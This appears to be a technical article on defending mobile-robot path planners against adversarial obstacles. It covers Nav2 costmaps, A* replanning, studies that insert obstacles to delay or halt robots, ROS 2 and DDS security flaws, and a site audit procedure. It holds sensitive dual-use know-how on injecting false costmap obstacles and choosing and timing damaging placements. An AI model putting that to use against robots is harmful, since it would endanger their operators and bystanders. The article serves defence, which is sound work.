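# Defending robot path planners against adversarial obstacles

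## How robots plan routes and how added obstacles disrupt them

A mobile robot that carries goods through a warehouse or along a pavement keeps a map, computes a route to its goal, follows that route, and computes another when something gets in the way. Rerouting lets the robot work among people, pallets and parked bicycles, but it also gives anyone who can add an obstacle to the map some control over where the robot goes and how long it takes. An adversarial obstacle is one that somebody adds to gain that control. It may be a cardboard box, a false laser reading or a few changed numbers in the robot's memory.

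### One delivery run

Many robots in research and industry run Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source framework that lets a robot's separate programs exchange messages. Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) presented Nav2 in *The Marathon 2* and ran it on two robots that covered 37.4 miles among students on a university campus. Other navigation software differs in detail but divides the work in much the same way. A Nav2 robot might, for example, have to carry a parcel from a loading bay to an office.

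The planner starts from a costmap, a grid that gives each patch of floor a penalty for crossing it and marks obstacles as impassable. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form, in which cells are five centimetres square and each holds a whole number from 0 to 255, with 254 meaning occupied and 255 meaning unknown. Several layers write to this grid in turn. The static layer supplies walls and shelves from a stored map. The obstacle layer adds what the sensors detect during the run, typically with a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. It treats each lidar reading as a ray, marking the cell at the far end as occupied and clearing the cells along the way. Robots of the 1980s kept a running probability for each cell, but the ROS 2 obstacle layer treats each reading as correct because laser scanners are accurate. One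 false reading can therefore put an obstacle on the map, where it stays until a later ray passes through the cell.

An inflation layer then spreads cost outwards from every occupied cell so that the robot's whole body, not just its centre, stays clear of obstacles. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), a benchmark on a small car-like vehicle, used these three layers with 5 cm cells, a vehicle radius of 24 cm and inflation out to 55 cm. With these dimensions, an adversary can close any aisle narrower than about a metre by adding a single occupied cell in the middle, because the vehicle needs 48 cm of clear floor to pass on either side.

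The global planner, the program that finds a whole route from the robot's position to its goal, searches the costmap. It often uses A* ("A-star"), a search algorithm from 1968. For each cell n that the search reaches, A* adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal, often the straight-line distance. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of the two. For example, it continues from a cell reached after 4 m with an estimated 6 m to go (sum 10) before one reached after 7 m with an estimated 5 m to go (sum 12). The search ends when the goal has the lowest sum. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the resulting route has the lowest cost possible on the grid.

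In Nav2's plain A* planner, a step of length d into a cell of cost c counts as d × (1 + w × c / c_max), where w is a weight set by the operator and c_max is the highest possible cost. The planner will therefore take a slightly longer route to stay farther from obstacles. The formula has no term for where an obstacle came from or how far to trust it. The search is also repeatable, so an outsider who runs A* with the same costmap, start, goal and settings will usually get the robot's route.

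The local planner, which Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* calls the controller, steers the robot along the route and around nearby obstacles. It turns the route into commands for speed and direction, using a smaller costmap that moves with the robot.

Suppose a stack of crates appears across the corridor when the robot is halfway to the office. The lidar detects the crates, the costmap changes, and the robot has to compute a new route during the run, which is called replanning. By default, according to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, the global planner runs again once a second, although close to the goal the robot keeps its current route as long as that route stays clear. Operators can instead choose the setting described in Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid*, which keeps the route until an obstacle invalidates it, a new goal arrives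 or ten seconds pass. This setting saves computation, but an obstacle that repeatedly appears and disappears would probably disrupt the robot more, because the robot could follow a detour for up to ten seconds after the obstacle had gone.

When the planner finds no route, Nav2 clears the global costmap and tries again. If that fails, it cycles through four recoveries: clearing both costmaps, spinning a quarter turn, waiting five seconds, and backing up 30 cm. The robot tries to navigate again after each one and gives up after six retries. Nav2's developers had false obstacles in mind, such as when a sensing fault leaves the map "full of fake obstacles". But clearing starts only after planning or steering has failed, so if an obstacle leaves a longer route open, the robot takes the detour. Clearing doesn't help with a real obstacle either, because the next scan puts it back on the map.

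### Three ways to add an obstacle

A placed obstacle is a real object that somebody deliberately puts in a robot's way. That person needs only an object, or their own body, and access to the place, with no password, map or knowledge of the robot's code. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports on Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who made a habit of standing in front of the food-delivery robots she met. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker with equally limited means and uses cardboard boxes and parked bicycles to attack self-driving software.

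When an attacker places a real obstacle, such as a box, in a robot's path, the lidar, camera and bumper all detect it correctly. No test for forged sensor data can therefore expose the attack, and the robot would crash if it drove on as if the box were absent. A defender can still question why the box was put there, and the robot can still choose how to respond.

A forged obstacle exists only in manipulated sensor readings. For example, an adversary might fire laser pulses at a lidar so that it registers an object in empty space. This takes special equipment, a line of sight and good aim. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists practical limits on how many points an adversary can fake and how close to the vehicle those points can be.

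A map-injected obstacle is written into the costmap by software, without a physical object or a false sensor reading. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used this method against robots that plan with A*. Their adversary must either have malicious software on the robot or be able to intercept and alter messages between two of its programs. To choose a good spot for the obstacle, the adversary also needs the map, the robot's current position and its goal. Szvoren and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the adversary has this information, since robots tend to work in the same building day after day.

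That foothold may be easier to gain than it sounds. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt its messages, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, notes that teams often leave these protections off because configuring them and managing certificates is burdensome. An attack can also succeed with the protections on. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), the adversary runs code alongside the robot's own application and changes messages before they reach the security layer, so the false messages go out with valid credentials. An attacker with the same foothold could alter a lidar message to forge an obstacle without a laser.

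### What the adversary wants

The mildest aim of an attack is to delay the robot. Szvoren and colleagues chose this aim because a robot that arrives late is less likely to set off an alarm than one that stops. Their program places only one obstacle and leaves some route open, so the robot keeps moving and nothing would trigger Nav2-style recoveries.

An adversary who wants a robot's cargo must divert the robot to a chosen spot. Szvoren and colleagues mention theft from delivery robots as a motive and point out that their attack could be adapted for this purpose. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) develops such an attack in simulation. A second robot poses as an obstacle and repeatedly appears on one side of the victim. The victim veers away each time until it ends up in a trap, such as a pothole, a cage or an area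 without radio contact.

A planner's caution alone can bring a robot to a complete halt. Wan and colleagues excluded objects directly ahead of the car, because a car should stop for those, and searched for objects that the software should have driven past. They found nine flaws in three planners from two open-source self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and seven of the flaws could stop the car permanently. In one case, Apollo added a safety margin of 40 cm to each roadside object and then checked whether a car 2.11 m wide still fitted. Boxes just outside both edges of the lane therefore reduced its usable width by 80 cm, so Apollo treated any lane narrower than 2.91 m as blocked, even though the lane was empty.

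The most dangerous attacks aim to make the robot collide with something. Szvoren and colleagues summarise experiments by Wu and colleagues, probably those in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (2024). In a "blindspot" attack, the adversary hides an object where the robot's sensors cannot see it, and the planner produces a route straight through it. Small changes to the surroundings raised collision rates to as much as 90%. Other changes prevented the planner from finding any valid path, with failure rates of up to 95%.

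Wider safety margins and readier braking make a robot less likely to collide with an obstacle but easier for an attacker to halt. Wan and colleagues suspect that commercial self-driving software favours caution because a single fatal crash can ruin a company. If so, that software is more vulnerable to attacks that cause halts than to attacks that cause collisions. A warehouse robot that ignored obstacles it was unsure about would be harder to halt but more likely to collide.

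### What the adversary sees and knows

A fixed adversary chooses all blockages before the run starts, for example by leaving boxes beside a lane at night and going home. The program by Szvoren and colleagues is close to a fixed adversary. It takes the robot's first planned route, tries an obstacle at each step along it, reruns A* every time, and keeps the position that makes the new route longest. The robot is already moving during this search, but the program doesn't use anything the robot does after the first plan.

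A reactive adversary watches the robot and chooses blockages during the run. The attacking robot studied by Li and colleagues starts with no information about its victim. Over repeated trials, it approaches the victim, records how it swerves, and infers how far it can detect obstacles and where it is heading. The attacker then fits a statistical model of the swerving to decide where to stand next. Li and colleagues made the attack easier by letting the attacker move faster than the victim and observe it without error. Watching the robot also makes timed injection possible, which means adding an obstacle when the robot reaches a chosen point along its route. For example, an adversary might block a long aisle when the robot has nearly reached the end, so that it must go all the way back.

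A defence-aware adversary knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. *Seeing is Not Believing* describes an intruder who changes messages before they are sent, because the security layer protects them in transit. The messages named in the paper carry camera images and joint positions, so applying the idea to costmaps is a small extrapolation. Knowing the defence is independent of when the adversary can act. An adversary may know the defence but have to choose every blockage in advance, or may react to the robot without knowing how the robot is defended.

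The number of blockages also matters. The blocking budget, k, is the maximum number the adversary can create in one run. Szvoren and colleagues set k at one obstacle.

Defenders often report that a known attack no longer works. Let L(D, a) be the delay that attack a causes when the robot uses defence D, and let a₀ be the attack that worked best on the undefended robot. A test against a fixed adversary, which keeps using a₀, measures only L(D, a₀). An adversary that knows the defence instead chooses whichever attack within reach maximises L(D, a). This maximum delay is at least L(D, a₀), and the test gives no upper bound on it.

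A defence that works against a fixed obstacle can be worse than no defence once the adversary adapts. In a small example, two separate aisles, 20 m and 24 m long, lead from the start to the goal. The robot normally takes the shorter one, so the adversary leaves a crate at its far end, where the robot detects it only on arrival. The robot drives 20 m, turns back, and takes the other aisle, for a total of 64 m. If the defender has the robot always try the longer aisle first, it covers only 24 m against the same crate. But an adversary who hears of the change can move the crate to the far end of the longer aisle. The robot then drives 24 m out, 24 m back and 20 m down the shorter aisle, for a total of 68 m, which is 4 m more than without the defence.

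### The defender's tasks

Szvoren and colleagues measured an attack but tested no defence. For most of a defender's tasks, the evidence therefore comes from graph theory, vehicle security and control, and each result needs checking to see whether it applies to a robot with a costmap.

The defender first measures how much delay one well-chosen obstacle can cause in a given building, then tries to keep map-injected obstacles out of the costmap and detect forged ones at the sensors. Physically placed obstacles will get past both defenses, so the robot needs a way to judge whether an obstacle is deliberate and a response for when it can't tell. It will usually have to replan, so the defender needs to know what replanning can guarantee when an adversary keeps closing routes. Before the run, the defender can also choose a route with short detours, or vary the route so that the adversary cannot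 tell where to put the obstacle. On any route, the robot must avoid hitting obstacles that appear late or chase it. Finally, the defender has to test these defenses against an adversary who knows about them.

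## Measuring how much delay one obstacle can cause

A defender can find a building's weak points by running the attacker's search on its map. For each position on a route, the search calculates how much farther the robot would travel if an obstacle appeared there. Szvoren and colleagues wrote a search of this kind as an attack and tested it on two robots. It delayed one robot by 86% in a narrow tunnel and by less than 2% at a turn, so a delay measured in one building does not reliably predict the delay in another.

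### Finding the worst position

The program reruns A* with one obstacle at a time, placed at each step of the planned route. It can skip the rest of the map because an obstacle that leaves the shortest route open doesn't delay the robot. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) had already described the same search for planning software in general. Its adversary deletes one action available to the planner, such as the move from one cell to the next. If the original plan has p actions, the search runs the planner p + 1 times and finds the most damaging single deletion, as long as the original plan was optimal.

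A deleted move is one edge of a graph, so the blocking budget of Vie and colleagues counts edges. A box on the floor removes many edges at once, which makes the search slightly harder. If the planned route runs close to one wall of an aisle, a box on the route may leave a gap on the far side, while the same box half a metre to the side closes the aisle. A thorough search therefore also tries positions beside the route.

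Vie and colleagues tested how often one deletion matters, using randomly selected problems in 15 × 15 mazes. They used D* Lite, a planner that repairs its route when the map changes instead of starting again. One deletion lengthened the route or cut off the goal in 66.9% of the problems, and two did so in 82.7%. In the rest, the robot may have had a second route that was just as short. Mazes probably offer fewer alternatives than most warehouses, so these percentages are a poor guide to any real site.

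The search also takes time, and the robot keeps moving during it. With steps of 5 cm, a 20 m route requires 400 runs of A*. If each run took 20 milliseconds, the search would take 8 seconds, and a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 4 m in that time. A route twice as long needs twice as many runs, and each run usually takes longer too.

Szvoren and colleagues ran the obstacle search in parallel with the robot's trip, because holding the robot back until the search finished would have added a pause before every trip. One thread plans the route and drives the robot, while the other searches for the best obstacle and inserts it after checking the last candidate position. By then, the robot has sometimes already passed the place where the obstacle is inserted.

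The defender shouldn't count on the search being slow. If a robot makes the same trip every day, the adversary can run the search overnight, store the answer, and wait for the robot to reach the right point.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated robot was a TurtleBot 3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot with a 360-degree laser scanner. The setting was a model warehouse in Gazebo, a simulator that roboticists often use with ROS. A* planned the routes, and a simple feedback controller steered. The attack ran as a malicious ROS node, an extra program within the robot's software. The robot started in the centre of the warehouse and drove to each of 23 goals, three times without the attack and three times with it.

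The attack added 17.78 seconds on average, or 36.01%. It tended to put obstacles in narrow passages and at corners, and it caused long delays on the left side of the warehouse, where the robot had little room to manoeuvre.

Szvoren and colleagues plotted travel time against straight-line distance to the goal and found that the trend was less steep with the attack than without it, so the attack did not cause more delay for distant goals. They speculate that beyond some threshold, extra distance may add little difficulty. Search time could also explain the pattern, since the search takes longest on long routes and the obstacle is then more likely to arrive late.

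For the real trials, Szvoren and colleagues used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and built the attack into its global planner. The Go1 walked through three small maps, called the tunnel, the turn and the t-wall, again with three runs per condition. The full design comes to 156 runs, although the paper reports 157.

| Setting | Mean delay | Mean delay, % | "Success rate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
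| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Tunnel (Go1) | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Turn (Go1) | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| T-wall (Go1) | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |

Szvoren and colleagues recorded whether each obstacle was in place before the robot reached its location, and the success rate appears to count only that. In the turn, the success rate was 100% but the delay was only 1.75%. The obstacle arrived in time on every run, but the robot had another route that was almost as short. The t-wall also has a rate of 100%, even though the obstacle did not fully redirect the robot there. In simulation, the rate of 91.3% matches 21 of the 23 goals, and the researchers attributed the failures to obstacles that appeared too late or in poor positions.

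It isn't clear that the attack delayed the robot in the turn. The figures imply a normal trip of about 13 seconds, and a legged robot's time could easily vary by 0.23 seconds from one run to the next. The results give only averages of three runs per condition, which isn't enough to tell whether the attack caused the difference. The tunnel result is much stronger evidence of a delay, because the attack added ten seconds to a trip of about twelve.

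Szvoren and colleagues also give an overall delay of 32.49% for the real robot, which is the plain average of the three maps. A different choice of maps would have given a very different figure. The researchers conclude, reasonably, that the robustness of A* depends heavily on where the robot works. A defender therefore has to measure the delay on site.

### Why the moment of discovery matters

Szvoren and colleagues observed that obstacles injected early in a trip caused smaller delays, because the robot had less ground to retrace. The difference can be large, as a small example shows.

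Two corridors lead from a loading bay to an office. Corridor A is 20 m long and has no side exits. Corridor B is 24 m long but has side passages, so one blockage on it adds at most 6 m. The robot normally takes A.

If the robot detects that A is blocked after 2 m, it walks back 2 m and takes B, for a total of 2 + 2 + 24 = 28 m. If it detects the blockage after 18 m, the total is 18 + 18 + 24 = 60 m, three times the normal trip. Each metre the robot walks in A before detecting the blockage adds two metres to the total.

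Sensors can shorten the trip back. If the blockage is a crate at 18 m and the robot sees it from 6 m away, the robot turns round at 12 m and travels 12 + 12 + 24 = 48 m. In a straight, empty corridor, a good lidar might detect the crate from the entrance and save almost the whole detour. An adversary with a real crate would therefore try to place it just beyond a bend or the end of a rack.

A long sensor range doesn't help in the same way against a map-injected obstacle, because the adversary can wait until the robot has travelled 18 m and then write an obstacle into the costmap just ahead, beyond the robot's stopping distance. The total is again 60 m, whatever the lidar's range.

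More generally, let x be the position of the obstacle and y the point on the route where the robot learns of it. The total distance is

C(x, y) = g(y) + D_x(y)

where g(y) is the distance already travelled and D_x(y) is the length of the robot's new route from y to the goal with the obstacle at x. In corridor A, g(y) = y and D_x(y) = y + 24, which gives C = 2y + 24.

The program by Szvoren and colleagues leaves y out. It reruns A* from the start, as if the robot had not moved, so it compares only D_x(start). In the example, that distance is 24 m for every position in corridor A, so the program would give the same score to an obstacle that adds 8 m to the robot's trip and one that adds 40 m. It replaces its stored position only when a new route is strictly longer, so it would keep the first blocking position it tried. That position is near the entrance, and the robot would probably have passed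 it before the search ended.

On a real map the lengths vary more, and the program clearly found damaging positions. This attack caused a 36% delay, but an adversary who also chose when to place the single obstacle could cause a longer one.

The example also shows why the shortest route may be a poor choice. Taking Corridor B adds 4 m to the trip when nothing is blocked, but one blockage can never make the trip longer than 30 m. Robust length quantifies this difference. It is the longest total distance the robot may have to travel if it arrives at one segment of its planned route and finds it blocked.

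### How other planners fail

A* finds a route whenever the grid contains one, so an obstacle that leaves a route open can only make the trip longer. Some other planners can fail even when a safe route exists.

Trajectory optimisers are one such family. They begin with a rough path and adjust it again and again to reduce a total cost, roughly

w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)

Here x is the trajectory and a is the positions of the obstacles. J_d penalises features such as jerky motion, J_c penalises closeness to obstacles, and the two weights set the balance between them. An adversary who moves an obstacle changes a, and therefore changes the function the planner tries to minimise.

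Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, tried to make the planner's objective function hard to minimise by raising its condition number, the ratio of its strongest curvature to its weakest. A function with a high condition number resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides. An optimiser that follows the slope tends to step from side to side and makes little progress along the valley, so it needs many more steps and may stop at a bad trajectory.

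The adversary, a second robot, can't see the function, so it watches how sharply the victim changes direction. It then moves to the side opposite whatever the victim is avoiding. Unlike the attacker that Li and colleagues studied, it never moves faster than its victim, but it knows the map and the victim's state.

Vemprala and Kapoor simulated 100 trials per condition with two planners for quadrotor drones, Loco and Fast, in a space full of obstacles. With default settings, the adversary, a second robot, cut the share of trips without a collision from 98% to 10% for Loco. For two versions of Fast, the share fell from 84% to 11% and from 88% to 16%. Nearly all the failures were collisions with fixed obstacles rather than with the adversary. When the second robot moved in a random straight line instead, the victim still reached its goal 90% of the time, so the damage came much more from where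 the adversary was than from its presence alone.

Vemprala and Kapoor also raised the weight on avoiding collisions. Success rates rose to 99% or 100% without the adversary and to between 44% and 53% under attack. The attack reacted to the victim's movements, but they did not redesign it for the new weights, so an adversary designed with this defence in mind might do better.

These planners are now several years old, and the work matters mainly as an early demonstration. It is still somewhat relevant to ground robots, because the Go1 in the trials by Szvoren and colleagues steered with a local planner, Timed-Elastic-Band, that also optimises a trajectory. Those trials did not attack the planner in this way.

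Attacks with stationary objects came later. Szvoren and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with the planner-failure and blindspot attacks, but their bibliography lists a different Wu's paper on a path-planning algorithm. The correct source is *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract, on the Civic and Responsible AI research group's *RAI and Robotics* publication page, gives the same failure and collision rates as Szvoren and colleagues. The tests used problems from an existing benchmark tool for planners.

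A search for long detours would miss a planner-failure attack, which leaves the planner without any path. It would also miss a blindspot attack, which relies on an obstacle missing from the map, because the search uses a map that shows every obstacle.

The planner-failure attack chooses positions by querying a planner repeatedly. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for attacks on robot arms. Its adversary knows the arm's joints and dimensions, the scene and the task, but never runs the victim's planner.

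The method first samples 15,000 arm positions that touch nothing and divides the space around the arm into 2 cm cubes. Each cube gets a score that rises with the number of sampled positions in which the arm passes through it. Positions count for more if the arm can move freely from them and has plenty of clearance, because planners tend to use such positions. The scores form a heat map of the space the arm needs most. For a given task, the program then places boxes with 5 cm sides one at a time, each where it covers the most remaining heat. The boxes must stay at least 10 cm from the start and the goal, so the adversary can't simply cover the goal.

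Tang and colleagues tested the boxes in simulation, using three planners in each of three tabletop scenes, and ran each of the nine combinations 500 times. The table gives the range of planning success across the combinations.

| How the boxes were positioned | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 75–98% | 75–99% | 73–99% |
| Attack by Wu and colleagues | 66–99% | 53–86% | 40–75% |
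| Heat map of Tang and colleagues | 62–83% | 22–65% | 0% |

A single box had fairly little effect. In one combination, planning succeeded 80.6% of the time with a box placed using the heat map and 81.0% with a box placed at random. Five boxes placed using the heat map stopped every planner in every scene. The attack by Wu and colleagues needed 9 to 18 boxes to do the same, and random placement needed 39 to 93.

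Each planner had five seconds and one attempt. The planners sample randomly, so they can run out of time even when a path exists. A 0% success rate therefore shows that they found no path in time, which is enough to halt a robot but doesn't prove that the boxes blocked every path.

The heat map took about 21 minutes to build, after which the program could place boxes for a new task in 1.27 seconds. The attack by Wu and colleagues took about 20 minutes for every task. When Tang and colleagues built one of their scenes with real boxes around a real arm, the planner sometimes succeeded with one box but consistently failed with three or five.

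Vemprala and Kapoor suggested, without testing it, that planners based on neural networks might resist attacks on optimisers. Tang and colleagues tried their boxes on two learned systems, OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into arm movements. With three boxes, success fell to 0% for OpenVLA and 14.2% for π0.5, and with five it was 0% for both. This attack differs from the attacks on optimisers, so the result doesn't settle whether Vemprala and Kapoor were right, but it shows that learned systems are also vulnerable to well-placed obstacles. The learned systems also failed less safely. They hesitated, drifted into a box and then got stuck, whereas an ordinary planner reported that it had found no path.

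None of these percentages applies to a warehouse robot, which moves in two dimensions and usually has wider gaps to pass through. A defender can still make a simple version of the heat map by counting how many of the site's routes pass through each cell. An adversary who doesn't know the robot's planner or its next job could use the same count to make a good guess at where to place an obstacle.

### Auditing a site

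The defender has a better map than most attackers, knows the planner's settings, and can run the search overnight. No published study has audited a working site in this way, so the procedure below extends the attack by Szvoren and colleagues by adding the moment of discovery.

1. List the robot's jobs, with the start, the goal and the frequency of each. Load the map, robot radius, inflation and planner settings that the robot actually uses.
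2. Compute the normal route for each job and measure it in metres. The planner's own cost includes a penalty for passing near walls, so it is the wrong unit for delay.
3. Choose the obstacles to test, such as a cardboard box, a standing person and a single occupied cell. Try each one at every step of the route, and at positions to either side where it would still close the route.
4. With the obstacle in place, search outwards from the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* without the estimate h, finds the new route from every free cell in one run. This gives D_x(y) for all discovery points together.
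5. Decide where the robot could learn of the obstacle. For a placed obstacle, take the point where the sensors would first have a clear view of it. For a map-injected obstacle, try every point on the route before the obstacle, because the adversary picks the moment.
6. Subtract the normal length from the largest C(x, y) and record the difference as the detour cost. Keep a separate list of positions that leave no route at all, since these stop the robot.
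7. Rank the positions by detour cost. A second ranking, with each cost multiplied by the frequency of the job, shows where repeated attacks would hurt most.

By the audit's measure, an obstacle injected into the map at 18 m in corridor A would add a detour of up to 40 m. A crate at the same spot, visible from 6 m away, would add 28 m.

Treating aisles as links in a network can save some computation on large sites. *Efficient Network Analysis Under Single Link Deletion* (2021) points out that the shortest routes from one starting point to all destinations form a tree, and that losing a link outside the tree changes none of those routes. If all trips begin at one loading bay, the defender can ignore the links outside the tree. However, the paper measures the damage from the starting point, so the defender still needs to rank the remaining links in a way that accounts for where the robot discovers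 that a link is blocked.

The audit so far assumes a single obstacle. Szvoren and colleagues point out that a real adversary might prefer several small objects, which could cause the same delay and attract less attention. Each extra obstacle multiplies the work, because an exhaustive search for k deletions takes on the order of p^k runs of the planner, according to Vie and colleagues. On the 400-step route above, at 20 milliseconds per run, searching for two deletions would take about 53 minutes and three about 15 days. Vie and colleagues also proved that finding the best set of deletions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

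For larger budgets, the defender has to approximate the worst placement. One method is to add obstacles one at a time, as Tang and colleagues do with their boxes, and keep the worst position at each stage. Another, for open floors without aisles, is to space the obstacles evenly. In *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption*, Zhou, Ceyhan and Charyyev (2025) simulated a traveller crossing a field of mines and harmless lookalikes. The traveller sees every object, but checking whether one is real adds to the cost of crossing. Evenly spaced objects raised that cost by up to 40% compared with randomly placed ones, while clusters lowered it by up to 25% because they left corridors open. An audit of a loading yard should therefore include evenly spaced obstacles as well as piles.

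The defender should then run the real robot on the highest-ranked routes, because a calculation in metres leaves out the time the robot spends turning, hesitating and recovering. Three runs per condition were enough to reveal the delay in the tunnel but left the delay in the turn uncertain. If the robot uses a trajectory optimiser, the test should also record failures and near misses, which a ranking by detour length doesn't cover.

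The same calculation can test a layout change before anyone moves a rack. Suppose the defender opens a 3 m passage from the midpoint of corridor A to the midpoint of corridor B. A robot that meets a blockage at 18 m now goes back 8 m, crosses over and follows B for its last 12 m. The trip falls from 60 m to 41 m, and the normal route through A stays the same length.

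## Keeping false obstacles out of the robot's map

An obstacle injected into the map exists only in software, so a defender can try to stop it there. The defender can first control which programs can change the map, and then compare the map with what the lidar detects.

### How a program can change the map

A robot built on ROS runs many programs, called nodes, which exchange data through named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message on a topic, every node subscribed to that topic receives it. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera node that publishes images for any node that needs them. Because the planner doesn't depend on who sends the data, developers can swap one lidar driver for another without changing the planner, but the planner will also accept data from an unauthorized node.

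In Nav2, one program publishes the stored map on a topic that the costmap's static layer subscribes to. ROS 2 lets several programs publish on the same topic, so a malicious program can publish a copy of the map with an extra wall, and the static layer will load it as an update.

ROS 2 normally carries its messages over DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industry standard for exchanging data between programs. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) points out that, by default, any program that can reach the network can join without proving its identity. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of weaknesses in self-driving software, notes that such a program can also change other programs' settings. An intruder could therefore close an aisle without adding an obstacle. For example, if the intruder raised a robot's radius setting from 24 cm to 40 cm, the planner would refuse every aisle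 narrower than 80 cm.

Messages also travel as plain text by default, so an intruder on the network can alter genuine ones. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation and Packet Timing*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) placed an attacking computer between a TurtleBot3 and its control station on Wi-Fi and replaced the robot's velocity commands with forged ones.

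### Certificates and permissions

ROS 2 has an optional defence called DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard that the robot's owner configures with a set of tools called SROS2. The owner sets up a certificate authority, a trusted key that signs an identity certificate for each program. Before two programs exchange data, each must prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. They then encrypt their messages and attach a code that reveals any change in transit.

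These steps keep strangers out, but a compromised camera program would still have a valid certificate. So the owner also signs a permission file for each program, listing the topics it may publish to and read from. For the costmap, the most important rule is that only the map server may publish the stored map. The owner should restrict services and settings in the same way, since an intruder could use them to load a different map.

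SROS2 assigns credentials to enclaves, groups of programs that share one security identity, so programs in the same enclave have the same permissions. An owner can create one enclave for each program or a single one for the whole robot, but in a single enclave the camera program would have the map server's permissions. Nav2 can also load its main programs into one process to save computation, in which case they share an identity. A defender who wants the map server to have separate permissions has to run it in its own process.

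SROS2 can draft the permissions by observing a running robot. This saves a lot of work, but if a malicious package is already running, the draft will also permit whatever that package publishes, so someone needs to read the list before signing it.

Some evidence suggests that the protection works against outsiders. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) enabled SROS2 on a small self-driving research car, the Quanser QCar2, and put an attacking vehicle on the same network. Without the car's credentials, the attacker could not even list the protected topics.

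Many owners still leave the protection off. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of ROS users in which 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots and only 26% had invested anything. Besides the work of managing certificates, Gonzales and colleagues blame the extra computation and larger messages, which they consider too much for the small computers on many robots. They give no measurements of this burden, so a defender should time the protection on the actual robot before ruling it out.

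As a lighter alternative, Gonzales and colleagues vary the time between velocity commands in a known statistical pattern. An intruder who intercepts and resends the commands disturbs the pattern, and the robot raises an alarm. They report that the method detected every forged command stream in their tests. But the check needs 250 messages, which takes five seconds at the robot's 50 commands per second. The method would be of little use for a stored map, which the map server may publish only once per run. An intruder who knew about the pattern might also learn to reproduce it, and the tests did not cover that case.

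### Published flaws and their status

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a formal model of ROS 2's communication, searched it for violations of the system's security rules, and found four flaws. Two allow a robot to keep permissions that its owner has withdrawn. In one, the robot saves its old permission file and presents it instead of the new one, and SROS2 accepts it because the signature is still valid. In the other, the robot keeps its old permissions by never restarting the program, because DDS reads permissions only at startup. The remaining two leak information about which programs use which topics, which would help an adversary choose a target.

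In trials with three TurtleBot3 robots, a hostile robot used the first two flaws to publish false positions for another robot. The victim drove into walls and other robots when its local obstacle avoidance was off, and stopped working when it was on. A robot that once had permission to update a shared map could presumably keep adding obstacles in the same way, though this attack injected none.

ROS 2's developers responded by documenting how to revoke old certificates by hand. No automatic solution existed when the paper appeared, and Deng and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully patch the first two flaws in a fleet with an unreliable network. Sakib and colleagues describe another known weakness. If a single authority signs both identities and permissions, a program can sign its own permission file and have it accepted. Using separate authorities should prevent this.

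Fast DDS, the DDS software usually used underneath ROS 2, has also had several flaws in the past two years. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-24807* (2025) describes how Fast DDS accepted permission files from an expired authority. Version 3.2.0 and updates to older versions fix this. OSV's *CVE-2025-67108* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives the maximum severity score of 10.0 to a fault in how version 3.3 checks whether certificates have been revoked. A defender who relies on revoking certificates should present a revoked one to the installed version and confirm that the robot rejects it.

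Several other flaws let an attacker crash Fast DDS. A crash adds no obstacle to the map, but it can halt a robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62599* (2026) describes a flaw that arises when security is on, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22591* (2026) describes one that needs only a single message from any program on the network. Updated versions fix both, but updates can be slow to reach robots. Debian's *CVE-2026-49861* lists another crash flaw as unfixed in the Linux distribution's packages, although the Fast DDS source code has a fix.

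### Recording where each obstacle came from

Permissions limit who can write to the map but don't record who wrote to it. According to Deng and colleagues, ROS 2 messages don't identify their publisher and SROS2 keeps no log, so it is hard to identify the attacker afterward. The DDS Security standard includes logging and data tagging, but ROS 2 had adopted neither.

The costmap discards more information when it combines its layers. Nav2 normally keeps the highest cost that any layer gives a cell, so an occupied cell looks the same whether it came from a wall, a scan or a malicious program. A defender could preserve the source by keeping a second grid that records which layer and program marked each occupied cell, when they did so, and which scan or map version they used.

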